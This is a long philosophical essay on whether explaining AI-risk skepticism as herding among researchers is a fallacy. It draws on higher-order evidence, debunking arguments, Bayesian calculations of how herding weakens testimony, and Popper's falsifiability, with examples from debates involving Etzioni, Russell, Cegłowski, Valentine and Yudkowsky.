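Dafoe and Russell didn't need to appeal to herding, because Etzioni's figures didn't support his claim. If he had asked the right question and nearly everyone had answered that there was no danger, it would have been fair to ask how many of them had reached that conclusion independently.

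Lewis explicitly allowed people to explain an error once they have shown that it is one. Etzioni followed this order in the 2014 passage. He first argued that the popular dystopia confuses intelligence with autonomy, and that expecting an AI to act for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Only then did he suggest that the confusion came from a fear of irrelevance. But the explanation is justified only if that argument succeeds. Russell's case for danger doesn't require a machine with purposes of its own, only one that pursues the objective people gave it. If Russell is right, the more careful worriers never had the confusion that Etzioni explained.

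Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who defended debunking arguments on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2021, thinks all this is too cautious. (A debunking argument holds that a belief deserves less trust because what caused it doesn't reliably produce true beliefs.) He accepts that origins sometimes don't matter. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, as the tobacco industry later emphasized, but there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking kills. Anyone who knows the proof that there is no largest prime number can be sure of the result, even if he was drunk when he learned it. But most beliefs lack that kind of support. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you stop taking the claim seriously. Boudry thinks only someone obsessed with deductive logic would call this a fallacy,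 and he doubts that the genetic fallacy is a useful idea.

He is right about the friend, but the example depends on how unlikely the claim was to begin with. The CIA taps very few people's phones, and the friend's word was the only reason to think it had tapped his, so the story is very improbable once you discount his word. If the friend were a well-known dissident in a police state, you might still want to look at the phone. With AI risk, people disagree from the outset about how likely the danger is. Someone who stops giving weight to the skeptics' agreement is left with the object-level arguments, which may still favor the skeptics.

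### Testing the objection

The complaint that herding diagnoses are Bulverism can now be set out as an argument:

1. A herding diagnosis gives a cause for the skeptics' belief that AI poses little danger.
2. The cause of a belief does not show that the belief is false.
3. People who offer the diagnosis offer it as a reason to think the skeptics are wrong.
4. They have not shown in any other way that the skeptics are wrong.
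5. To treat people as wrong merely because of what caused their belief is Bulverism.
6. Therefore, people who offer a herding diagnosis are guilty of Bulverism.

Premise 2 is safe enough because contrary teenagers like Klement's are rare. Premises 3 and 4 are the weak points because they are claims about what particular people said and meant, which varies among people who explain skepticism.

Both are true of a reader who commented on Etzioni's views in a discussion titled *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI gather. "It must be motivated cognition," the reader wrote, refusing to believe that a smart person could reach such a conclusion without an enormous blind spot. The reader was alleging bias in general rather than herding, but the logic is the same. The comment is Bulverism because its only evidence for the blind spot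 is that Etzioni disagrees, and his disagreement is evidence of one only if he is wrong.

Premise 3 fails for at least part of what David Krueger said. He had at first taken AI researchers' calm as evidence that there was little to worry about. Once he traced that calm to the field's history of failed hype, he had reason to stop treating it as evidence. If his history is right, that inference is sound even if AI turns out to be perfectly safe. But a reader of his column could easily take the history as proof that the researchers are mistaken, and Krueger had little incentive to prevent that, since he was also arguing that the danger is real.

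Premise 4 fails, or nearly fails, for Russell's suspicion that tribalism lay behind the AI100 panel's sentence about superhuman robots. Before suggesting a motive, he asked in parentheses what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. This refutation is brief but fairly good. Even Maciej Cegłowski, one of the most scornful skeptics, grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Since Russell had given a reason to think the panel was wrong, he could fairly ask why it held that view. He still needed evidence that tribalism was the cause, and he had very little.

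So the same sentence about professional norms can be a fallacy in one conversation and a fair reply in another. It can also become a fallacy partway through a conversation. A speaker might begin by saying, fairly, that the skeptical majority may rest on very few independent judgments, and later talk as if she had shown that the majority is wrong. This shift is easy to miss because she can make it without changing anything she says about the researchers.

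Accusing someone of Bulverism can also be a way to evade a question. *Argument Evaluation in Philosophy* (2019) analyzes the accusation of a genetic fallacy as a strategic move that philosophers make in debate. If a skeptic supports his view by saying that most of his colleagues agree with him, but protests when somebody asks why they agree, he is avoiding questions about his own evidence.

### Luddites, believers and crying infants

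Skeptics have psychologized at least as readily as their opponents. Yampolskiy collected the names they had used for worried colleagues and their ideas, including "luddite," "technophobic," "paranoid" and "crypto-religious." In 2015 Robert Atkinson, the president of a technology think tank, wrote of "Luddite-induced paranoia." In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) found this bizarre, especially because Atkinson had chaired a panel that summer at which experts testified on the subject.

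Luddism is a poor explanation for why AI researchers worry about AI. The original Luddites were textile workers who smashed machines that threatened their wages, whereas many of the early warnings about AI came from people who were building it. Russell compares the accusation to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the fission reaction. Fear of new machines may well explain why some members of the public worry about AI, but it can't be the main reason for a computer scientist who has spent thirty years making the machines more capable.

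In the 2016 article on Bostrom, Etzioni also quoted an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. After Dafoe and Russell accused him of an ad hominem attack, he did apologize for this quotation, both to Bostrom and in print, and agreed that everyone should avoid such attacks. The comparison was rude, but it wasn't Bulverism, because it didn't try to explain why Bostrom held his views.

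Cegłowski, a web developer, offers a more interesting explanation in his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016). He is impressed by how clever the believers are, and wonders whether very smart people might be especially vulnerable to a kind of religious conversion about AI. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years, and who persuade you within an hour with an ironclad case. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all your experience suggests that they are a cult. Cegłowski thinks you should trust your experience over the argument. He admits that he is very easily persuaded himself, and that late-night radio shows about UFOs used to frighten him so much that he would pull over under a streetlight.

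Later in the talk he lists how belief in superintelligence resembles a religion. Believers expect an omnipotent, omniscient machine that is either benevolent or the Devil and may offer immortality. They also believe the end is near, and they need money. People still find this comparison persuasive, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk in June.

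One of Bostrom's defenders on LessWrong called part of the talk "classic Bulverism." The defender was objecting to an early remark that computers taking over the world are a staple of science fiction, which he or she read as dismissing an idea by its suspected source. Applying the label to the whole talk would be unfair, because Cegłowski gives eleven arguments against Bostrom before he sets out the resemblance to religion. Some are jokes, but others are serious. He argues that a huge advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee control over a less intelligent creature, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also argues that a mind can't simply operate on the part of itself that is good at self-improvement, because minds are too interconnected. Another of his arguments is that people can't build a secure webcam, let alone a machine whose good values will survive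 thousands of rounds of self-modification. This one supports Bostrom's side, since it is more or less what Bostrom is afraid of.

The religious comparison is weaker than these arguments, though it isn't Bulverism either. Cegłowski legitimately offers it to people who find the case for risk convincing, as a reason to distrust their conviction. But a resemblance to religion doesn't show how anyone came to believe something. Climate campaigners also warn of catastrophe, say that time is short and ask for donations, and nobody can predict future temperatures from that. Immortality is part of the hope that AI will go well, and a person can fear AI without sharing that hope. Cegłowski's opening story doesn't support the comparison either. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Judged only by its form, this was an apocalyptic fantasy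 among people too smart for their own good, but as Bostrom's defender noted, the physicists dealt with it by doing the calculation.

The most personal of these explanations came from inside the worried community. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) recalls that his parents had lived through one predicted end of the world after another, from unbreathable air by the 1970s to the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. His father thought that people who couldn't face their own deaths projected the fear onto the world. Valentine suspects an earlier cause. He supposes that many very smart people suffered as infants because nobody held them, before they had any concept of a mother or even of time. That pain might affect how they see reality, and describing the world as horrifying would be their only way of crying. They would feel a little heard when others agreed that the world is terrifying,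 but nobody would have actually comforted them, so they would have to cry louder.

He hedges this heavily. He says there is "a real concern" about AI, isn't attached to the details of the theory, and concedes that anyone confident in their view of the danger could sensibly ignore the theory because it is hard to falsify. He asks only that the community stop and reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, but more dire.

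Several readers were unimpressed by the trauma theory, and one said it was too much like Bulverism. Valentine answered that he didn't mean to make his opponents wrong by definition, and that he wanted to agree on signs that would show whether he was right. Another reader thought the theory was worse than assuming people were wrong, because it also implied that they couldn't judge the question for themselves. Readers also objected that plenty of people with no connection to LessWrong think AI could be catastrophic, and that it would be strange if early trauma had distorted so many accomplished researchers' judgment on this subject but not in the rest of their work.

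Calling the essay Bulverism is too harsh, because Valentine accepts that the problem is real. But he lacks evidence for his explanation. He doesn't report that any worried person had the childhood he describes, or that such childhoods are more common among worried people than among others.

### One rule for both sides

A worried researcher who rejects all of this as pop psychology can consistently believe that her skeptical colleagues are following the herd only if she has better evidence for that than there is for the explanations she rejects. So far the difference isn't large. Krueger's evidence was ten years of conversations in machine learning, and Valentine had spent about fourteen years in the rationalist community when he wrote his essay. If long experience as an insider entitles one of them to say what his colleagues' real reasons are, it seems to entitle the other as well.

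Trauma is also the less important half of Valentine's theory. The other half is that people in a group amplify one another's alarm, so frightening ideas spread whether or not they are accurate. This is very close to saying that people worried about AI risk are herding. It relies on the same ordinary tendency to conform as the herding explanation of skeptics, and requires no speculation about infancy. A person can reasonably find conformity more plausible than buried trauma. But if she accepts anecdotes as enough evidence of conformity on one side, she should accept them for the other side too.

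The same double standard appears in lists of biases. In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. One critic complained that they discussed biases that might make such estimates too high but not biases that might make them too low. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommended policies that would do some good even if the risk was negligible. But if nobody knows the probability, the risk could also be high, and the critic asked why the policies shouldn't have to do some good in that case too.

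The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the other side. Yampolskiy says that cognitive biases make most people, including AI researchers, underrate the danger. He names optimism bias, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, but doesn't name any bias as a reason people might overrate it. Yet confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what you already think, would also make a frightened person more frightened. Anyone can assemble a list like this for either conclusion, and its length mostly reflects the time spent compiling it.

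To accept herding rather than a rival explanation, a defender would need evidence of herding besides the skepticism itself, since we would expect skepticism both from people who fear ridicule and from people who have found a flaw in the argument. For example, researchers might sound more worried when they answer anonymously, or those who depend most on their colleagues' approval might be more skeptical than others who know the arguments equally well. The defender would also have to look for the same pattern among people who are worried about AI risk.

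One reader of Valentine's essay showed how this might work for a psychological theory. The reader argued that predicting when AI will arrive is emotionally gripping but less important for strategy than its popularity suggests, while technical work on understanding what happens inside AI models is strategically important but emotionally dull. People moved by fear would therefore spend too much time on forecasts, while people moved by the problem would be willing to do the dull work. The reader had only an impression that both groups exist and that the frightened one is probably larger, and it depends on the reader's own view of what matters strategically. But an outsider can observe how people spend their time without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

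Herding is much easier to investigate than trauma, because researchers can answer questions about whom they listen to and what they keep quiet about, but nobody can report what happened to them before they could form memories. Herding is therefore a better hypothesis to start with, for skeptics and worriers alike, but anyone who defends it still has to ask researchers those questions.

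## How can the social cause of a belief count as evidence?

Evidence that machine learning researchers took their view of AI risk from colleagues would make their agreement less reassuring, though it wouldn't show that AI is dangerous. With a few assumptions, we can estimate how much less reassuring their agreement would be.

### A doctor who hasn't slept

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and writes a prescription before a nurse tells him he has been awake for 36 hours. He becomes less confident in the diagnosis and decides to recheck it. His new information is only about himself, as in Klement's example of the stressed mathematician.

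The nurse gave him higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* says that an uncontroversial definition is hard to find. Its examples include learning that an equally thoughtful and well-informed person disagrees with you, and realizing that you would have had a different religion if you had grown up somewhere else.

In another of Christensen's examples, two friends, a man and a woman, always split the restaurant bill after adding a 20 percent tip in their heads. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often. If he gets $43 and she gets $45, Christensen thinks the man should become about equally confident in the two answers. He can't conclude that she slipped this time just because he got $43, since his own arithmetic is in dispute. If she had also got $43, he could have been surer of it, unless she had only copied his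 answer.

In Christensen's most extreme case, a volunteer for an experiment drinks some coffee and solves a practice puzzle. From the premises that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, he concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80 percent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal. This volunteer is immune and his reasoning was flawless, but Christensen thinks the volunteer should still lose much of his confidence. He can't argue that he must be immune because his answer is obviously right, since people affected by the drug would say the same about their wrong answers. Some people Christensen has met think the volunteer should stay fully confident, and others think he should be at most 20 percent sure.

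A friend who works through the same puzzle without drinking the drugged coffee has no reason to doubt the answer, even if she knows about the drug. Higher-order evidence can therefore matter to one person and not to another who has the same information. Similarly, a skeptic who learns that she has probably been copying her colleagues should recheck her view, but someone who has studied the arguments independently need not, unless he also has a reason to distrust himself.

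### Losing a reason and gaining the opposite one

Most people who hear about AI risk are in neither position. They have no worked-out view to recheck, and they treat a researcher's opinion much like a thermometer reading. For them, evidence of herding is what the philosopher John Pollock called an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that some evidence supports a conclusion, rather than a reason to think the conclusion is false.

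Christensen discusses a standard example, an object that looks red. If you learn that red lights are shining on it, its appearance stops being a good reason to think it is red. But you haven't learned that it is white, because a red object would look red under those lights too. If a friend who had seen it in daylight told you it was white, you would have a reason to believe it isn't red.

A researcher who herds would have dismissed the danger whether or not it was real, so her dismissal isn't evidence for or against it. An outsider who relied on her and then learns that she herds goes back to whatever he would have thought if he had never heard from her. That may still be a big change. If her word was all that kept him calm, he will be more worried than before, and he could easily mistake this for having learned something about AI.

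### What a debunking argument has to show

People who use a herding diagnosis in this way are making a debunking argument. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman lists more than a dozen subjects on which philosophers have used such arguments, including color, free will, mathematics, morality and religion.

Identifying a belief's cause isn't enough to discredit it, because every belief has causes and some of them are good reasons. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. This memory is both part of the cause of his belief and his justification for it. A debunker therefore also has to show that the cause would have produced the belief about as readily if the belief were false.

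Copying a colleague's opinion can pass this test. If a researcher knows that her colleague has studied the question carefully, his opinion is a decent reason for hers, just as the name Owen is a decent reason to think the baby is a boy. But an outsider who hears both of them and counts two independent judgments is counting his twice.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) examines arguments that try to undermine people's values by pointing to the evolutionary origins of those values. He notes that these arguments presuppose metaethical objectivism, roughly the view that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone feels. If there were no such answers, it would make little sense to complain that evolution had led people away from them. Debunking arguments about AI opinions avoid this difficulty, because whether an AI system would escape human control doesn't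 depend on how anyone feels about it.

### Ten dismissals

A hypothetical example shows how much herding can weaken the evidence that researchers' skepticism provides. Each researcher either dismisses the risk or raises the alarm. A share *h* of them would dismiss the risk whether or not it is real. The rest judge independently, and each dismisses it with probability 0.3 if it is real and 0.7 if it isn't. An outsider can't tell which researchers are independent.

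To see what one dismissal is worth, he divides the chance of hearing it if the risk is real by the chance of hearing it if the risk isn't. This gives the likelihood ratio:

(*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*)) / (*h* + 0.7(1 − *h*))

He then multiplies his odds that the risk is real by this ratio. A ratio well below 1 should reassure him a good deal, and a ratio of 1 shouldn't change his odds. The last column of the table assumes he starts at even odds and then hears ten researchers dismiss the risk.

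| Share who would dismiss the risk either way (*h*) | Likelihood ratio of one dismissal | Probability of the risk after ten dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 40% |

If no researchers herd, ten dismissals lower an outsider's probability of danger from 50 percent to almost zero. If nine in ten herd, the same dismissals lower it only to 40 percent. An outsider who had assumed that all the researchers were independent, and then learned that nine in ten herd, would therefore raise his estimate from almost zero to 40 percent. But however large the share of herders, *h*, is, his estimate never exceeds the original 50 percent, because herding weakens the skeptics' testimony without making it evidence of danger.

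The table assumes that researchers who herd follow a general view in the field, not the particular people the outsider has heard from. In an information cascade, they copy some of those people instead. If two independent researchers dismiss the risk and eight others copy them, the outsider should respond as if he had heard only the first two, which leaves the risk at about 16 percent. He would be more reassured than in the last row of the table, because he knows that two of the ten thought for themselves.

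Even when *h* is 0.9, a tenth of the researchers are still independent, so a large enough survey can make up for the herding, but only if the outsider knows *h* quite precisely. Say that 93 percent of a very large field dismisses the risk. He should expect that result if 90 percent of researchers herd and the risk is real, but also if about 77 percent herd and the risk isn't real. He could never tell which is the case by collecting more answers to the same question, so he would have to find out how the researchers formed their views.

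On these assumptions, researchers who herd never raise the alarm, so anyone who does must have judged for herself. Her alarm multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, however large *h* is. If *h* is 0.9 and the outsider hears nine dismissals and one alarm, he should put the risk at about 61 percent, which is higher than his starting estimate.

This result depends on nobody herding toward alarm. Suppose that half of the remaining tenth would raise the alarm whether or not the risk was real, perhaps because they work in a group where everyone expects disaster. Then, given the same nine dismissals and one alarm, the probability that the risk is real is about 52 percent, and the dissenter has hardly changed the estimate. Anyone who discounts the skeptics for herding without asking whether the dissenters also herd will overrate the danger.

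### When agreement would be a warning

Skeptics' agreement would be evidence of danger only if they were more likely to dismiss the risk when it was real than when it wasn't. Such sources, like Klement's contrary teenager, are rare, but a field could become one if the danger caused the herding. Perhaps AI can only be catastrophic if it is very powerful, very powerful AI makes its developers rich, and rich companies put more pressure on their researchers to sound calm. If AI is weak and harmless, nobody minds what the researchers say. Yampolskiy's comparison with the tobacco companies comes close to this argument, since a company has more to hide if its product kills people.

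But the effect would have to be large. If the independent researchers are the same as before and nobody would herd if AI is harmless, more than 57 percent would have to herd if it is dangerous for their dismissals to count as evidence of danger. If 30 percent would herd even if AI is harmless, more than 70 percent would have to herd if it is dangerous. None of the worried researchers who diagnosed their colleagues' skepticism between 2017 and 2023 gave evidence of a difference that large.

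### Why arguments are different

All these calculations treat a dismissal as a verdict given without reasons. But researchers often give reasons, and an outsider who can follow them has much less need to trust the researcher. Yudkowsky explained why in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), ten years before he wrote about the silent panel.

He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener sensibly believes the geologist. But if both present full technical cases that are equally good, and their references check out, a listener who knows enough to judge them has at most a little more reason to believe the geologist.

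Yudkowsky compares this to a sidewalk that gets wet from a sprinkler. The sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night, and when it is on there is a 90 percent chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9 percent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and finding out that it is also night makes no difference. The night mattered only because it told you something about the sprinkler. Similarly, an expert's opinion matters because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Once you have the argument itself, the opinion adds little:

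P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

By the same reasoning, attributing a skeptic's argument to herding doesn't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did. Even if they had adopted this view only to please their colleagues at Princeton, the history of electricity would be just as good a guide to AI. Someone who thinks it is a bad guide has to say how AI differs from electricity. Likewise, ten skeptics who repeat the point about electricity have made only one argument.

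Yudkowsky admits that nobody can do without authority completely. An expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that nobody has mentioned, and judging a single step in an argument may take intuitions she spent thirty years acquiring. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people hardly ever give a full technical case to an audience able to assess it, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought that people rely too much on authority when they could partly assess the arguments. He added that "even experts exhibit herd behavior."

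A reader who joined the discussion seventeen years later thought the opposite mistake was now more common. Popular cranks often out-debate experts, and their audiences wrongly believe they understand enough to pick the winner. In the dispute over AI, a listener who can't tell a good argument about neural networks from a bad one is still relying on the speaker, even after listening for an hour, so evidence that the speaker is herding still matters to him.

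Herding can also affect which arguments a listener hears. If a field rewards people for finding flaws in the case for AI risk and ignores those who repair them, the flaws will be better known than the repairs. This doesn't weaken any particular objection, but a listener who has heard ten objections and no replies shouldn't assume that there are no replies. Their absence may only reflect how researchers spent their time.

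### The dispute over Yudkowsky's track record

People who worry about AI have argued over the same issue with regard to one of their own, Yudkowsky. His essay "Death with Dignity" presented humanity as virtually certain to die soon. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, responded in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk more weight than those of other established researchers. As evidence, he listed dramatic predictions Yudkowsky had made over the years that looked wrong or overconfident in hindsight. As a very young man, for instance, Yudkowsky had thought that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade.

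Some readers disliked the whole approach. One objected that Yudkowsky had set out his arguments at length, so people who disagreed should answer those instead of attacking his credibility. Skeptics make much the same complaint when their views are attributed to herding.

Garfinkel had a good reply. "Death with Dignity" contained no substantial new arguments, and he couldn't imagine a similar essay by somebody else having nearly as much influence. If readers became more frightened because Yudkowsky was frightened, they were already treating his judgment as evidence, and they needed to know how good it was. Garfinkel also pointed out that most people have to rely on somebody else's judgment. If he had ten hours to form a view on some use of nanotechnology, he would spend little of that time trying to learn the chemistry.

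Garfinkel's main critic, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, thought the post drew far too strong a conclusion. Ngo wrote that for people who help invent a subject, as Yudkowsky had, "a mixed track record is the price of entry," and that those with cleaner records had mostly avoided big claims. He thought people should defer to others mainly on which ideas to take seriously, and less on exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually original without giving unusually accurate estimates. He said everyone in that community already took AI risk seriously and still needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5 percent or 99 percent.

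Ngo made another objection that bears on herding. A researcher can report either her own impression or what she believes after adjusting for everyone else's opinion. The adjusted opinions will usually have a better track record. But if people listen mainly to those who adjust, they end up deferring to people who are deferring to others, and the few who look at the question for themselves lose their influence. A community that is trying to be careful about whom it trusts could start an information cascade this way.

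Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't supported his central claim properly. He had picked the examples that came to mind, and acknowledged in the post that they were cherry-picked. He said he should have either defended the comparison with other researchers or presented the list only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. That seems right, because judging how often someone is wrong requires counting his successes too, and judging whether he is worse than his colleagues requires examining their records in the same way.

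Still, it was fair to raise the subject, just as it is fair to ask about herding when a skeptic cites the number of experts who agree with him, because in both cases people are being asked to rely on somebody's opinion. Garfinkel also had better evidence than most people who diagnose herding. A track record shows directly how often a person has been right, whereas saying that a researcher herds only gives a reason to suspect that she is unreliable. If skeptics' forecasts about AI had failed much more often than other people's, an outsider could discount their next ones without knowing their field's professional norms.

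### Does debunking spread to every belief?

Everyone's opinions depend partly on where they grew up, whom they studied with and whom they eat lunch with. If that were enough to discredit an opinion, it would discredit almost every opinion, including the opinions of the people who use this argument. Lewis made this point to the followers of Freud and Marx.

Vavova (2016) discusses this problem in *Irrelevant Influences* through the case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between sentences that are true by their meaning alone and sentences whose truth depends on how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, apparently because he had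 gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that learning your upbringing led you to a belief needn't disturb you. If you have good reasons for the belief, you can count yourself lucky to have been brought up that way. Vavova answers that this reasoning would let people ignore even the plainest evidence of error. A person who learns that a hypnotist made him believe Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt the belief, even though the hypnotist has no connection with Maine's government.

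White suggests instead that Cohen's real worry is disagreement, because equally able people at Harvard had reached the opposite view. Vavova objects that if a dictator brainwashed an entire country, nobody in it would disagree, but their beliefs would still be suspect. If she is right, even a field's unanimous view would be suspect if its members had reached it by herding.

Her own solution depends on the difference between possible and probable error. In her main example, people in an experiment watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell them that hidden cues in the video primed half of them to read the data in a particular way. A participant can't reply that pet therapy works and that she therefore wasn't primed, since there is about a 50 percent chance that she was. Someone might in principle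 have primed an experimenter too, but the experimenter has no evidence of this, so she doesn't need to revise her beliefs.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. By "independent" she means that the reason can't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule, on which people must revise *unless* they have independent reason to think they are reliable. Nobody could satisfy that rule for all their beliefs at once, because setting them all aside would leave nothing to judge with. Under her rule, debunking doesn't threaten every belief, because people have no specific evidence of error for most of them. The rule gives less guidance on how much to revise, which Vavova says depends on the details.

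The rule applies to both sides of the argument about AI. A worried researcher can't infer that skeptics are herding from the fact that they disagree with her, which is how the LessWrong reader inferred that Etzioni had a blind spot. A skeptic who learns that her field punishes people for expressing alarm can't reply that there is no danger and that she therefore reached the truth by luck.

It also isn't enough to say that people conform, since that is true of everyone. To single out the skeptics, one would need evidence that the pressure on them is stronger or less connected to the truth. Kahane found a similar difficulty in ethics, where a philosopher who uses evolution to debunk a rival's moral view faces a broader version of the same argument that threatens his own. Such evidence about social pressure could exist. In Vavova's example, if the leading philosopher at Harvard had been very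 charismatic and the one at Oxford a bore, Cohen could reasonably have worried less about his own Oxford education.

Opinions about AI risk correlate with workplace, as opinions about Cohen's distinction did with university, but this correlation is harder to interpret. Cohen didn't choose Oxford for its views on meaning, so Oxford must have influenced him. But people who are worried about AI tend to choose jobs in AI safety, as one of Yampolskiy's readers pointed out, and some people who go into ordinary machine learning must have already heard the arguments and found them unconvincing. If so, the two groups would disagree even if nobody in either had copied a colleague.

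Learning about an influence on a belief also sometimes makes someone uneasy without justifying giving up the belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these gray cases and argues that they give a person a reason to do something about the worry. A skeptic who has heard the herding diagnosis but has no particular evidence about herself is probably in this position. She could read the best case for AI risk again, or ask the colleague whose opinion she had trusted how he reached it.

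## Could a herding diagnosis be shown to be wrong?

Suppose the skeptic rereads the best case for AI risk and still finds it unconvincing. Someone determined to believe that she follows the herd can say that fear of her colleagues kept her from reading it fairly. He treats her silence as fear, her denial as motivated reasoning and her agreement as candor, so nothing she does could show him that he is wrong.

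Unfalsifiability is a separate problem from Bulverism. Someone may answer all the skeptics' arguments before explaining their skepticism as herding, but the explanation will still be worthless if it fits anything anyone might do.

### Popper and the drowning child

In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, the philosopher Popper (1962) recalls how he came to distrust such explanations in Vienna in 1919. His friends who admired Marx, Freud or the psychologist Alfred Adler saw confirmations of these thinkers' theories everywhere, and attributed other people's disbelief to class interest or untreated repressions. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately explained the case without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience." Popper replied that Adler would presumably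 now add this case to that experience.

Popper then imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse, and it would have been refuted if Arthur Eddington's expedition had found them in their usual places. Popper concludes that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions like Einstein's.

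The two men could just as well be two machine learning researchers speaking to the same audience. One says that fears of extinction are silly, and an observer says she wants the audience's approval. The other says that AI may kill everyone, and the observer says she must have had the courage to resist the pressure. Because he can explain either statement this way, he learns nothing about either researcher by doing so.

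He also makes an arithmetic mistake if he thinks every response supports him. Suppose he starts with even odds that a particular researcher is herding. He expects herders to keep quiet 60 percent of the time, dismiss the risk 30 percent of the time and voice alarm 10 percent of the time. He expects independent thinkers to do the same things 30, 40 and 30 percent of the time. Her silence should then raise his estimate to 67 percent, but a dismissal should lower it to 43 percent and an alarm to 25 percent. These numbers are invented, but any others would also have to add up to 100 percent for each group. So if silence is more likely from herders, at least one other response must be less likely from them and count against his diagnosis.

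### Would a herder admit it?

A defender of the herding diagnosis can fairly answer that people who herd would deny it. A researcher who adjusts her stated views to protect her reputation is unlikely to admit it in public, and one who sincerely believes what she copied from her colleagues may not know that she copied it.

Freud said something similar about his critics. He thought they had repressed wishes of their own, and that their objections were the same resistance his patients put up. Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, calls this an epistemic defense mechanism, a feature built into a belief system that deflects criticism. He contrasts it with an immunizing strategy, an argument that believers bring in from outside to protect the system. Freud's reply is a defense mechanism because, if he was right about the mind, his critics would indeed have resisted. But they would also have objected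 if he was wrong and they had noticed, so their objections were no evidence for his theory. In the same way, a skeptic's denial that she is herding is very weak evidence either way, and it is a mistake to treat it as a confession.

Boudry, who developed these ideas with the philosopher Johan Braeckman, describes other evasions that could be open to a defender of the herding diagnosis. One is to retreat to a weaker claim when questioned. Boudry borrows an example from Evelyn Waugh's novel *Brideshead Revisited*, in which a priest asks Rex Mottram, who wants to become a Catholic, what it would mean if the Pope predicted rain and none fell. Mottram supposes that it would be "sort of raining spiritually," but people would be too sinful to see it. Someone makes a similar retreat if they claim that researchers dismiss AI risk because of their peers and then, when challenged, explain that everybody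 is influenced by the people around them. Nobody disputes the weaker claim, and it is just as true of researchers who worry about AI risk.

Another evasion is to infer a cause only from the effect it is supposed to explain. Freud held that healthy people have the same repressed wishes as neurotic people, so he had to explain why they weren't ill. He said that the difference lay in the amount of libido, and admitted that he could judge the amount only after the illness had appeared. A defender of the herding diagnosis does the same if he says that a silent researcher was under strong pressure and an outspoken one under weak pressure, but can't measure the pressure without looking at who spoke.

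Someone who makes a herding diagnosis can sometimes legitimately revise it when evidence counts against it. Boudry notes that philosophers of science have largely given up the simple version of Popper's rule, because good scientists also protect their central ideas by changing secondary assumptions. Suppose someone blames self-censorship, but a survey finds that researchers say the same things anonymously as they do in public. He could switch to saying that the field is in an information cascade, in which people sincerely hold opinions they have copied. The switch is legitimate if he now expects most skeptics to name the same few colleagues as the source of their view, and gives up the diagnosis if they don't. If he instead proposes another mechanism each time a prediction fails, he is only protecting his conclusion.

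### Smoke through a vent

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay about the missing fire alarm relies on an experiment in which the researchers could easily have found no herding. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) let white smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Among students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who had been told to stay calm.

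In a third version, three real students sat together. In five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student on his own, somebody would have done so in about 98 percent of groups, rather than about 38 percent.

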